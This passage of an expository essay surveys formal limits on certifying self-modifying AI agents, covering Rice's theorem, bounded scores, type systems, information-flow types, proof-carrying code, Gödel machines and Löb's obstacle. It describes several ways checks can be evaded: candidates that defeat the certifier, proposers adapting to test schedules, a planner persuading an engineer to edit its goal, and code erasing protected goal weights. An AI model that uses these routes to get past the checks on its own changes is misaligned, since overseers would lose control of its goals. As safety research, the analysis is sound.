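1. For any program $x$, let $b(x)$ be the program that runs $x$ on the text of $x$, treats the output as a new program, and runs this new program on the input that $b(x)$ received. To write $b(x)$ down, one only has to insert the text of $x$ into a template.
2. Let $k$ be the program that takes any $x$ and outputs $f(b(x))$.
3. Let $n$ be $b(k)$.

When $n$ runs, it first runs $k$ on the text of $k$. The output is $f(b(k))$, which is $f(n)$. Then $n$ runs $f(n)$ on its own input, so $n$ and $f(n)$ behave alike.

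The same argument works if we replace the simple score with any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some program than for another. The candidate $q$ then imitates the worse program if the certifier accepts $q$ and the better one if the certifier rejects $q$. The expected utility that a realistic agent assigns to a new policy is one such score.

### Searching for an improvement instead

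An agent might try to avoid the problem by aiming only to find one good candidate whenever its list of proposals contains one, rather than to judge every candidate correctly.

Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too. Their *searcher* receives the current agent and the code of a program that generates a possibly infinite list of proposals. It must always halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and *weakly complete* if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

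A given searcher fails on a list that consists of one candidate $q$ followed by endless copies of $p$, where $J(p) = 0$ as before. The candidate $q$ runs the searcher on this list. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher returns anything else, $q$ outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list. The searcher has then either returned a copy of $p$, which is unsound, or wrongly reported that there is nothing to find. The recursion theorem again makes the self-reference possible, this time for the program that generates the list.

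### Randomness and secrecy

The candidate $q$ works by predicting the certifier's verdict. Tossing coins can make the verdict unpredictable, but a coin-tossing certifier that always halts must still err with probability more than 1/3 on some pair of programs. Suppose it erred with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. Because it halts on every sequence of tosses, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair. A deterministic program could go through all of these runs, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a certifier that never errs, which is impossible.

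Hiding the certifier's code doesn't restore the guarantee either. It makes $q$ harder for someone else to write, but $q$ exists whether or not anyone can write it. Moser and colleagues add that secrecy weakens with use, since every verdict gives the proposer more evidence about how the certifier works. Secrecy is especially hard for a self-modifying agent, because the same program may both propose and check changes. Giving the certifier a memory doesn't help, because the original argument applies to it in each state its memory can reach.

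The theorems apply only to computable procedures, so they do not cover a check that consults a person, who may or may not be right about the change.

Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical technique, and say their theorem about certifiers is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They do claim to add an explicit candidate that defeats the certifier, a result about search, a result about randomness, and an account of when guarantees are possible again and what they still fail to control. The explicit candidate is the least novel of these. A standard proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem in the same way, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) had already described an AI model that runs its verifier on its own code and does the opposite. The result about search goes further, because finding one improvement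 looks easier than classifying every candidate.

### What a proof-based check must miss

An agent can keep soundness by accepting $q$ only if it comes with a proof, in some fixed, sound formal system, that $J(q) > J(p)$. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, uses this kind of check. Moser and colleagues show that every such check misses infinitely many real improvements.

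The argument compares two sets of pairs $(p,q)$. A computer can list every pair that the check would ever accept by going through all possible proofs one after another. But no computer can list every pair in which $q$ is an improvement. If one could, then for a fixed $q$ that outputs 1, it could list every $p$ that fails to output 1. One could then decide whether any given $p$ outputs 1 by running it while watching the list, since either the run would produce a 1 or $p$ would appear on the list. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. So the check misses some improvements, and it must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, one could complete the list by adding them by hand.

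With this particular score, the hard part is proving that the *old* agent fails. If the agent already has a proof that $J(p)=0$, then for any improvement $q$, it can prove that $q$ scores higher by recording the run in which $q$ outputs 1. One finished run is enough because the score depends on a single input.

In the chocolate problem, winning depends on infinitely many inputs, and the difficulty lies in the new program. The program D described earlier wins exactly when A never stops. If a sound proof-based check missed only finitely many winners, one could decide whether any given A stops by running A while searching for a proof that D wins. Either A would stop, or the search would find a proof, or D would be one of the finitely many winners the check misses. No method can decide this for every A, so the check must reject infinitely many winners, however strong its formal system is. It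 may still accept infinitely many others.

### Time limits and what they hide

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by replacing $J$ with a *bounded score* $J_T$, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The agent also limits the number of proposals to $B$ and the time for generating each one to $T_E$ steps. The searcher generates the proposals one at a time, runs each for at most $T$ steps, and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. It always halts within $B(T_E+T)+T$ simulated steps. Any proposal it returns raises the bounded score, and it finds such a proposal if the $B$ proposals include one and each can be generated within $T_E$ steps.

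The candidate that defeated the unbounded searcher scores 0 here because it runs out of time. It would have to run the whole search before answering, and the search includes simulating candidates for up to $T$ steps each.

The searcher can calculate the limits from the agent and the list of proposals, provided it fixes them before the search begins. The method also extends to agents that interact with an environment, if there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of rounds is fixed, computation in each round is limited, and all probabilities and rewards are computable rational numbers. The expected reward is then a finite sum, though it may be very long, since ten possible observations in each of twenty rounds give up to $10^{20}$ histories.

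These guarantees concern only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall at every step of a chain of updates that the check correctly accepts. Suppose there are six tasks. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts those it gets right within the time limit. The agent starts as $p_0$ and goes through three updates:

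| Program | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The check counts only the gain, because the ruined task was already too slow to score a point. No program here refers to itself or is designed to deceive the check.

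The decline has a limit in this example. The bounded score counts only the tasks that a program gets right in time, so the true score can never be lower. Any further update must raise the bounded score to at least 4, and the true score must then be at least 4 as well. The true score therefore never falls below the bounded score that the agent started with, but this invariant is useless to an agent that started at 0. A test that sometimes gave points for wrong answers would not guarantee even this.

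Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine updates and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a limit long enough to count the slow answers, $p_0$ would score 6 and $p_1$ would score 5, so the check would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues do not say how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Does this rule out certifying a general agent?

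In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time. He calls a system general if it can perform any computation and modify itself without restriction.

For a system that does not change, he relies on Rice's theorem when the possible inputs are unlimited. For finite systems he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is true in all finite structures. He infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed configuration, though it may take hopelessly long.

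He models self-modification as a fixed rule $\Phi$ that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that successors of programs that behave alike also behave alike, that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a permanently silent program counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether $\Phi$ preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status, which depends only on a program's behaviour. He concludes that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

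The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. In this counterexample, a program is safe if it says yes when asked whether to take the chocolate. $\Phi$ produces a new program that behaves like the old one, with two exceptions. It answers the chocolate question as the old program answered a second question, and it answers a third question with a number one higher than the old program gave. This rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. For example, it makes a program unsafe if that program says yes to the chocolate question and no to the second. But if a program says yes to both, so does its successor, and by induction so does every later one. We have therefore certified that such a program will always be safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing because the number keeps rising.

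The theorem also doesn't settle the practical case in which the agent already knows that its current program is safe. Suppose $\Phi$ replaces every program with the same unsafe one. No algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, but only because none can decide which programs were unsafe to begin with. If we know that a program is safe, we also know that its successor will be unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any check that only tests a program on finitely many inputs will accept some unsafe programs, unless it rejects programs that pass all its tests. His proof uses a program that behaves well on the tested inputs and badly on all others. He extends this result to every check that halts, arguing that such a check can inspect only a limited part of a program's behaviour. But a check can also read the code. If a program's only instruction is to return yes, reading the code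 is enough to establish that it returns yes on every input.

He notes that his theorem may not apply if the agent restricts itself to a fixed set of permitted changes, which would somewhat reduce its ability to improve. An agent with a sound check has restricted itself in a similar way. His results do exclude a universal verifier that always gives the right answer for any general system and any rule of self-modification.

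### Choosing programs that one can verify

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns *arbitrary* AI systems, and a designer doesn't have to start from an arbitrary one. The paper proposes starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields an infinite class of systems, and the same kind of induction that works for an invariant shows that they all have the property.

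Melo and colleagues emphasize halting in their title, but it helps less than they suggest. They point out that a feed-forward neural network always halts, and that if its inputs have a fixed length of $L$ bits, one can in principle check all $2^L$ of them. They call this intractable. An input of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has more than $10^{240}$ possible values. If inputs can be any length, halting is not enough even in principle, as D shows. They also stress that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

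They suggest an easier method for systems that halt. A *judge function* examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any bad output with a harmless default. This guarantees good outputs without analyzing the system that produced them. The method works for the first question in the chocolate problem, since the judge only has to replace any refusal with a yes. It doesn't solve the second question, because a judge that approves all and only good successors would have to determine which programs are winners. The judge has to use a sound but incomplete test, such as accepting only exact copies.

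Melo and colleagues note that an agent can run forever even if the model inside it always halts, because the agent can call the model in a loop. They propose forcing the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, but that would also end self-improvement. An agent meant to run indefinitely needs an invariant instead, which is a property that stays true after every step.

The approach of building from verified parts doesn't have this limitation, and it is compatible with a good deal of generality. Consider programs with the following three parts:

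1. If the question is about chocolate, say yes.
2. If the question is about a successor, accept it exactly when its first two parts are identical to the ones in this program.
3. For any other question, run some further code, which may be anything at all but cannot alter the first two parts or interfere with how they run.

Such programs exist because the recursion theorem lets the second part refer to its own text. Each one takes the chocolate and accepts only programs of the same form, so each is a winner. The check compares two pieces of text and always halts. Yet the third part can perform any computation, and it can change without limit from one successor to the next.

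The check rejects many winners, including any whose first part uses different wording. More seriously, the check doesn't constrain the third part. This is harmless in the chocolate problem, where the goal depends on a single answer that fixed code can give. But a chess-playing agent's goal depends on every move it makes, so the code the agent has the most reason to improve is also the code that could change its goal.

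## Sound checks on program structure

Freezing the code that answers the chocolate question protects one answer, but a planner is useful only if its code can change. A check on a new planner must therefore accept very different programs while guaranteeing something about what they all do. Programmers already use such a check, called a *type system*, which is a set of rules that assigns each part of a program a description, its type, and rejects programs whose parts do not fit together.

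### How types constrain what a program can do

In the textbook chapter *Type Safety*, Robert Harper uses a small language with numbers and strings of text. The language has a typing rule for each way of building an expression. The rule for addition is

$$\frac{e_1 : \text{num} \qquad e_2 : \text{num}}{e_1 + e_2 : \text{num}}$$

which means that if $e_1$ and $e_2$ both have the type num, so does $e_1 + e_2$. To check $(2+3)+4$, a type checker first finds that 2 and 3 are numbers, so $2+3$ has the type num, and so does the whole expression. It rejects the sum of 2 and the string "cat" because no rule covers it. The checker never runs the program, and it always halts because each rule refers only to smaller parts of the expression.

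A program gets *stuck* if it has not finished but has no next step, for example because it has to add a number to a string. *Type soundness* is the theorem that a program that passes the type checker never gets stuck. The usual method of proof goes back to Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. In its modern form, it combines two theorems:

- *Preservation*: if an expression has type $\tau$ and takes a step, the result also has type $\tau$.
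- *Progress*: an expression that has a type is either finished or can take another step.

The proofs go through the rules one at a time, using induction. For progress, take a sum $e_1+e_2$ of type num, whose parts must also have type num. If either part is unfinished, then by induction it can take a step, and so can the sum. If both are finished, they are numbers, because a finished expression of type num is always a number, and the computer can add them. For preservation, suppose $e_1$ takes a step and becomes $e_1'$. By induction $e_1'$ also has type num, so the typing rule gives $e_1'+e_2$ the type num.

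Having a type is therefore an invariant of the running program. By preservation, a program that has a type still has one after each step, just as the property $G$ in the chocolate problem passed from each program to the successors it accepted. A single check of the code is enough to show that the invariant holds in a run of any length.

### Why a type checker rejects good programs

OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, an online computer science textbook, describes a program that runs a complicated test, returns 5 if the test succeeds, and otherwise does something ill-typed. Even if the test always succeeds, so that the program always returns 5, the type checker rejects it because the rules require both branches to have a type.

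A more advanced checker might recognise this test, but by the argument behind Rice's theorem, no checker can recognise all such tests. A sound type checker therefore always rejects some programs that would run well.

Designers can choose which errors the checker must rule out before a program runs. In Harper's example, the obvious rule for division gives $3/0$ the type num, but the program then gets stuck. One remedy is to strengthen the type system so that it accepts a division only if it can establish that the divisor isn't zero, which is hard to do without rejecting too many programs. The more common remedy is to test the divisor when the program runs and signal an error if it is zero. Progress then holds in a weaker form, in which a well-typed program is finished, can take a step, or has signalled an error. For a self-modifying agent, a run-time test means that the error appears only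 after the successor has taken over. That is acceptable if the agent can fall back on the old planner, but much less so if the old planner is gone.

Type soundness alone also guarantees very little about an agent's goals, since a planner can pick the worst plan every time and never get stuck. To guarantee more, the agent has to give the planner a more informative type.

### A planner that cannot see the scores

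Suppose the agent keeps its scoring function, which expresses its goal, and lets a successor supply any planner of the following type:

$$\text{choose} : \forall S.\; (S \to S \to \text{Bool}) \to (\text{Plan} \to S) \to \text{Plan}^{+} \to \text{Plan}$$

The arrows separate the planner's inputs from one another and from its output. For any type of score $S$, the planner receives a way of comparing two scores, a function that gives each plan a score, and a non-empty list of plans. It returns a plan. The symbol $\forall S$ makes the type of score *abstract*, so the planner has to work for every possible $S$ and can't rely on scores being numbers. It can only compare two scores to find which is lower.

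The agent can therefore conclude, without reading the rest of the planner's code, that the planner's choice stays the same if someone changes the scores but keeps their order. For example, the planner chooses the same plan whether three plans score 2, 5 and 9 or 20, 50 and 90.

The result is a case of *parametricity*, an idea the computer scientist John Reynolds developed from the belief that the meaning of a well-typed program should never depend on how the computer represents its primitive types. In *Theorems for free!*, Wadler (1989) showed that Reynolds's theorem also yields facts about particular functions from their types alone. His first example is a function that takes a list of items of any type and returns a list of items of the same type. The function has no operations for the items themselves, so it can only rearrange, drop or repeat them. One can therefore reverse the letters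 a, b, c and then replace each with its character code, or replace them first and then reverse the list. Both orders give 99, 98, 97.

In the general theorem, each type stands for a relation between two sets of values. For an ordinary type such as Plan or Bool, two values are related only if they are equal. For an abstract type, any relation is allowed. Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs. The theorem is that every well-typed program is related to itself. Wadler proves it by induction over the typing rules, as in a proof of type soundness.

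For the planner, the argument goes as follows:

1. Relate each old score to the new one: 2 to 20, 5 to 50 and 9 to 90.
2. The two comparison functions are related, because comparing two old scores gives the same answer as comparing the corresponding new ones.
3. The two scoring functions are related, because they give each plan an old score and the corresponding new score.
4. The list of plans is the same in both cases, so it is related to itself.
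5. By the theorem, the planner's two outputs are related. They are plans, so they are equal.

The argument does not depend on which plan the planner chooses. It holds for every list of plans and every planner of this type, including planners the agent could not have written, and the agent only has to run a type checker to apply it.

The scores may also change unevenly, say from 2, 5 and 9 to 2, 3 and 1,000, as long as their order stays the same. This planner can't average scores, so the scoring function has to calculate each plan's expected utility and pass that to the planner. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the uneven change of utilities in the holiday example, which reversed the agent's decision by reversing the order of the expected utilities.

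### Closing the gap with a refinement type

The planner may still ignore the scores or use them perversely. Suppose the list contains the plans walk, bus and train, in that order, and compare four candidate planners:

| Planner | Choice with scores 2, 5, 9 | Choice with scores 20, 50, 90 | Has the required type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Train | Train | Yes |
| Lowest score | Walk | Walk | Yes |
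| First in alphabetical order | Bus | Bus | Yes |
| First score above 10, or else the last plan | Train | Walk | No |

The type excludes only the last planner, which would have to compare a score with the number 10. The alphabetical planner passes because Plan is an ordinary type, so the planner can read the plans' contents. It could even return a plan that isn't on the list. Making Plan abstract as well would prevent both, but the planner that picks the lowest score would still pass.

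A *refinement type* solves this by adding a logical condition to an ordinary type. "A number other than zero" is a refinement type, and it is what a checker needs in order to rule out division by zero. If $L$ is the list of plans, the planner's output should have the type

$$\{\, r : \text{Plan} \;\mid\; r \in L \text{ and } \text{score}(p) \le \text{score}(r) \text{ for every } p \in L \,\}.$$

Suppose a planner goes through the list and remembers the best plan so far. To show that it meets the condition, its author supplies the invariant that the remembered plan scores at least as high as every plan already examined. This holds after the first plan. If the next plan scores higher, it replaces the remembered one and also beats everything that came before. Otherwise the planner keeps the remembered plan, which scores at least as high as the new one. When the list ends, the planner has examined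 every plan, so the condition holds. A checker can turn these steps into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic prover. If the prover fails to prove them, the checker has to reject the planner, even if the planner is correct.

The argument relies on score comparisons being transitive, meaning that if one score beats a second and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third. Parametricity did not need this. A comparison function under which the third score beat the first would still have the right type, but a list of plans might then have no best one.

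This refinement type determines which plan the planner chooses, except when plans tie. A new planner can therefore be faster but can't choose better plans from the same list. That is too strict if the list has a million plans and the agent has time to examine only a thousand. A weaker condition requires the new planner's choice to score at least as high as the old planner's. A new planner can meet this condition by running the old planner, searching further, and returning the better of the two results. If every successor meets it, the score of the plan chosen from the same list never falls from one version to the next, although the agent still can't predict which plan any version will choose.

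### When the programming language undermines the guarantee

Parametricity is a theorem about a language, so one poorly chosen language feature can make it false. Wadler's example is Miranda, a programming language with an equality test that works on values of any type. A function that uses this test can give a different result when a change merges two different values into one. This does no harm in the planner example, because an order-preserving change never makes two different scores equal. A built-in operation that turned any value into text would be worse, because the planner could then read its scores as numbers.

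Unrestricted recursion also weakens the theorem because it allows programs that never finish. The planner is then guaranteed only to choose the same plan under both sets of scores or to fail to answer under both. A language can avoid this by restricting recursion. Wadler notes that the pure language in his paper has no general recursion, so its programs always finish, and that it can still express every function that can be proved, in a strong form of arithmetic, to always give an answer. But the language can't express its own interpreter.

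Memory that a program can change raises a further problem. In *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a module that issues numbered symbols. A private counter starts at 0 and goes up by one with each new symbol, so every symbol's number is below the counter. They then add an instruction called `gremlin` to the language, which either does nothing or sets some whole number in memory to 0. Progress and preservation still hold, because replacing one whole number with 0 leaves a program well typed. But if `gremlin` resets the counter after the module has issued symbol 0, that symbol fails the module's own test that a symbol's number is below the counter.

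In an agent, the private number could be a weight in the scoring function. The planner could then erase part of the goal even though it passes the type checker and the usual soundness theorem holds. Timany and colleagues point out that `gremlin` exaggerates a real feature. Java code could use an interface called reflection to inspect and change private data in other parts of a program, and programmers could not block this until version 9.

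Timany and colleagues therefore recommend proving a stronger theorem, *semantic* type soundness, under which code has a type if it behaves as the type requires, whatever instructions it uses inside. Programmers can then combine code that passes the ordinary checker with code that fails it but has been separately proved to behave as required. Someone has to supply those separate proofs, because no algorithm can decide semantic typing in general.

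### What can influence the goal

*Information-flow types* address the erased goal more directly by tracking which data can affect which other data. Suppose an agent labels the weights in its scoring function "protected" and the text it reads on the web "outside". The type system forbids copying outside data into a protected variable. It also forbids a less obvious route:

> if the text contains "urgent", set the weight to 1; otherwise set it to 0.

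This instruction makes the weight depend on the text without copying it. The type system therefore also rejects any change to a protected variable inside a branch whose condition depends on outside data.

These rules guarantee *non-interference*, which means that if two runs of the program start with the same protected data but different outside data, and both finish, they end with the same protected data. The agent can thus establish, without listing the pages it might read, that no web page will change its scoring function through the program's own instructions. It can apply the same rules to a new planner by labelling everything the planner produces as outside data.

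As usual, the check rejects some harmless programs. If both branches of the instruction above set the weight to 1, the text doesn't affect the weight, but simple versions of the rules still reject the instruction.

A larger problem is that designers may want some outside data to affect the goal, such as corrections from the people in charge, and then have to make an exception for one channel. The types still guarantee that nothing else affects the goal, but they can't establish that what comes through the channel is a genuine correction. They also don't cover influences outside the program. A planner might persuade an engineer to edit the scoring function, and the proof would miss this for the same reason that a simulation of Bird and Layzell's circuit would have missed its makeshift radio.

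### Comparing the new program with the old

The checks so far examine one program at a time. A *simulation relation* connects two, so an agent can use it to show that a rewritten part still does what the old part did. It pairs states of the new program with states of the old one and must meet two conditions:

- The programs start in paired states.
- Whenever the new program takes a step from one of a pair of states, the old program can respond with the same visible output and reach a state paired with the new one.

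By induction, the old program could have produced any sequence of outputs that the new one produces.

For example, suppose an old module stores every temperature reading and adds them all up whenever it needs the average, while a new module stores only the number of readings and their total. A state of the new module matches a state of the old one if its two numbers are the length and sum of the old module's list. When a reading of 20 arrives, the old list grows by one entry, the new count rises by 1 and the total rises by 20, so the states still match. Matching states also give the same average. A few lines of algebra therefore cover any number of readings, even though the modules store different things. The logic in *A Logic for Parametric Polymorphism* derives this method of proof from parametricity, which implies that a program that uses such a module only through its abstract type behaves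 the same with either version. De Blanc's method for translating goals looked for an approximate match of this kind between two models of the world.

Exact agreement suits the scoring function but is too strict for a planner that is meant to improve. The agent can instead compare the new planner with a specification that leaves some freedom, such as "return any plan that scores at least as high as the old planner's choice". A simulation in this direction checks only that the new planner produces no forbidden output, so a program that does nothing passes. The agent therefore also has to require that the new planner eventually returns a plan.

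### Checking many states at once

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a way to automatically find the invariants that these proofs use. It runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, chosen to include every value that could occur.

Suppose an agent has a budget $b$ of 10 and repeatedly follows the rule "if $b$ is at least 3, spend 3". We describe the possible budgets at the start of each round by a lowest and a highest value:

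| Pass | Budgets considered so far | Results of one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 0 to 7 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 7 |

After the fifth pass, another pass produces nothing outside the range 0 to 10, so the analysis can stop. It has proved that the agent never overspends, however long it runs. The real budget only takes the values 10, 7, 4 and 1, but the analysis can't rule out 2, so it would reject this program if the specification prohibited a budget of 2.

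In this example the range stops growing by itself. In others it could grow forever, and to halt, the analysis then has to jump to a much wider range. This loses precision but not soundness, since the wider range still includes every value that can occur.

### Making the proposer supply the proof

For a complicated planner, even a good automatic analysis may find no proof. The proposer may know one, having designed the planner to meet the condition. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that whoever supplies a program should supply the proof with it. For a self-modifying agent, the procedure would be:

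1. The agent states the property that every new planner must have.
2. The proposer sends a planner together with a proof, including any invariants the proof needs.
3. The agent computes from the planner's actual code a formula that is true only if the planner has the property.
4. A small checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that it proves this formula.

The agent has to trust only the checking side, as in the theorem-proving program LCF, so the proposer may even be hostile. If someone alters the planner after writing the proof, step 3 produces a different formula. The agent then rejects the altered planner unless the old proof also proves the new formula, in which case the altered planner is safe too.

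The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct but isn't itself proved. It consists of the program that computes the formula, the proof checker, the axioms and the description of how the computer executes code. If that description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the actual computer.

The stated property may also be the wrong one. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (2026), Fedorin points out that whether a program meets its specification is entirely separate from whether the specification serves its purpose. For example, a proof that a planner always returns the highest-scoring plan does not ensure good plans if the scores are bad.

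### A fixed approval routine

A design with a fixed outer program and a replaceable inner one combines these methods. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who worked on verification, argued for a similar design in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser. He described an agent as a loop that repeatedly calls a chooser to pick an action, updates its model of the world and calculates the utility. A self-modification replaces only the chooser.

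Steinhardt conceded that verifying arbitrary choosers would be difficult and probably undecidable. But an agent that designs its own chooser can make it easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible world states into finitely many regions and record that one region leads to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. This is a form of abstract interpretation, and a computer can always work out which regions are reachable. Alternatively, the agent could require a proof with every proposed chooser. Steinhardt acknowledged that this would exclude choosers that are safe but not provably safe, but he did not think it very restrictive. His view is compatible with Moser and colleagues' result that a proof-based check misses infinitely many improvements, because the ones it accepts may still be good enough.

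However, Steinhardt's example property is flawed. He suggested proving that, after some finite time, the new chooser will always yield more utility than the old one. This doesn't limit how long the new chooser may do worse. It also fails over a chain of replacements, because the agent might replace each chooser before its improvement begins and so do badly forever.

A better property is one that survives a replacement at any moment. Let $I$ be a set of acceptable states, and accept a chooser only if

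$$\text{for every state } s \in I, \text{ every action it may pick in } s \text{ leads to a state in } I.$$

If the agent starts in $I$, it stays there however often it changes choosers. The check has to cover every state in $I$ because a new chooser may take over in any of them. In the budget example, let $I$ contain all states with a budget of at least 0. A chooser that spends 3 exactly three times is safe if it starts with 10, since it ends with 1. But if it takes over when only 1 is left, its first purchase brings the budget to −2. The check therefore has to reject it, even though an analysis that started from 10 would accept it.

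The design uses a single approval routine that every chooser must pass before it runs, so nobody has to reason about a chain of different routines. If its designers are right that the check is sound and that no chooser can tamper with it, the guarantee holds after a million replacements for the same reason that it holds after one. The design extends the earlier program, which had two fixed parts and a free third part, and whose check did not limit what the third part could do. In the new design the third part can still change, but its type and proof restrict what it does.

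This also allows many ordinary improvements. Another commenter imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes next to a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button, and the planner may also propose changes to the agent's own code. The commenter asked whether the module would block replacing bubble sort with merge sort, a faster sorting method. If the module has to predict how any edit will affect the arm, it may well veto this one. A structural check only needs a proof that the new method returns the same items in the right order, which is easy to write.

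The drawback is that the approval routine and its logic can never improve. A slow sorting method in the routine will stay there. If an excellent planner's correctness proof needs an axiom the routine lacks, the routine will always reject the planner. Any mistake in the specification is also permanent. The routine also describes acceptable states in terms its designers chose, so if the agent adopts a better theory of the world, its approval routine may still refer to the old one, as with de Blanc's agent whose goal referred to classical atoms.

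If nearly all the possible improvements lie in the chooser, keeping the routine fixed sacrifices little for a lasting guarantee. Steinhardt took the success of program analysis on fairly complex systems as evidence for this, and asked for concrete examples in which the approach would fail. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI replied in the same discussion that nobody could give a realistic example, because nobody could yet write down a generally intelligent agent that acts in the real world. Fallenstein expected later agents to use design principles that the first designers would not understand, and so thought an agent would need to approve a successor on the general ground that the successor accepts only safe programs.

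Steinhardt's design relies on that same reason once, when people judge the first agent safe because it accepts only choosers with valid proofs. To replace its approval routine, the agent has to make this judgement itself about a routine like its own, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that.

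## Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning trustworthy

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is worth making.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a better program. The machine's utility is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

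The searcher works in a formal system whose axioms describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the initial program, including the searcher itself;
- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds to the machine's actions;
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that combines them.

The system also contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs that write them. These programs can lengthen a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they can't add an invalid step. Another instruction records the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed.

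The searcher divides its time so that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best of these small programs would take alone. That factor can be enormous, about $10^{20}$ if the best program consists of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 10.

The machine installs a candidate program only after proving a *target theorem* about it:

$$u(\text{switch to the candidate at time } t) > u(\text{keep running the old program at time } t).$$

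The right-hand side includes any better program that the old one might still find. For example, suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns 1 per step. Installing a new program takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The searcher has found a program that earns 2 per step, and after another 100,000 steps it would find one that earns 3.

| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
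| Install the first program, which deletes the searcher | 1,998,000 |
| Keep the old program and install the better one later | 2,797,000 |
| Install a version of the first program that keeps the searcher, then install the better one later | 2,894,000 |

The target theorem is true only for the version that keeps the searcher, rather than deleting it. But to prove the theorem for that version, the machine has to reason about a rewrite that its successor has not yet found.

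Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that whenever the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem is almost the same statement. The optimality theorem adds only the assumption that the formal system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction.

Consistency is too weak an assumption. Suppose one axiom wrongly states that pulling a certain lever always gives a reward. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may correctly prove from them that it should spend its life pulling the lever, but it will get no reward. The theorem needs the system to be sound, at least for target theorems. So the machine assumes that its axioms are true and verifies that a rewrite raises expected utility under that assumption. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the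 optimality theorem to a scheme for self-improving language models, with the same assumption.

The target theorem doesn't require the successor to keep any particular part of the old program, not even the utility function. As a safeguard, Schmidhuber has the machine judge a change to its utility function by the present one, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues do. His answer to the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive is similar. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is good for all the later changes it affects. The successor will accept those later changes based on proofs that nobody has seen yet, so the machine has to prove something about those proofs in advance.

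### An agent that acts only on proofs

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a simpler agent. Agent A has a goal and a formal system T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. Suppose A could build an agent B that has the same goal, the same system and the same rule, but is faster. Write $\varphi(b)$ for "action $b$ achieves the goal" and $\Box$ for "T proves that". To justify building B, A would naturally reason as follows:

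1. If B takes an action $b$, then $\Box\varphi(b)$.
2. If $\Box\varphi(b)$, then $\varphi(b)$.
3. So if B takes an action $b$, then $\varphi(b)$.

A can establish the first line by reading B's code. The second line is a claim that T is trustworthy, and A has to prove it *in T*, because A acts only on what T proves.

If A knew which action B would take and had B's proof of $\varphi(b)$, it could check the proof and so prove $\varphi(b)$ itself, without needing the second line. But A can't foresee B's actions, so it needs the second line for every action open to B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that A has to affirm in advance that any such judgement B might make is correct, not just endorse one particular judgement.

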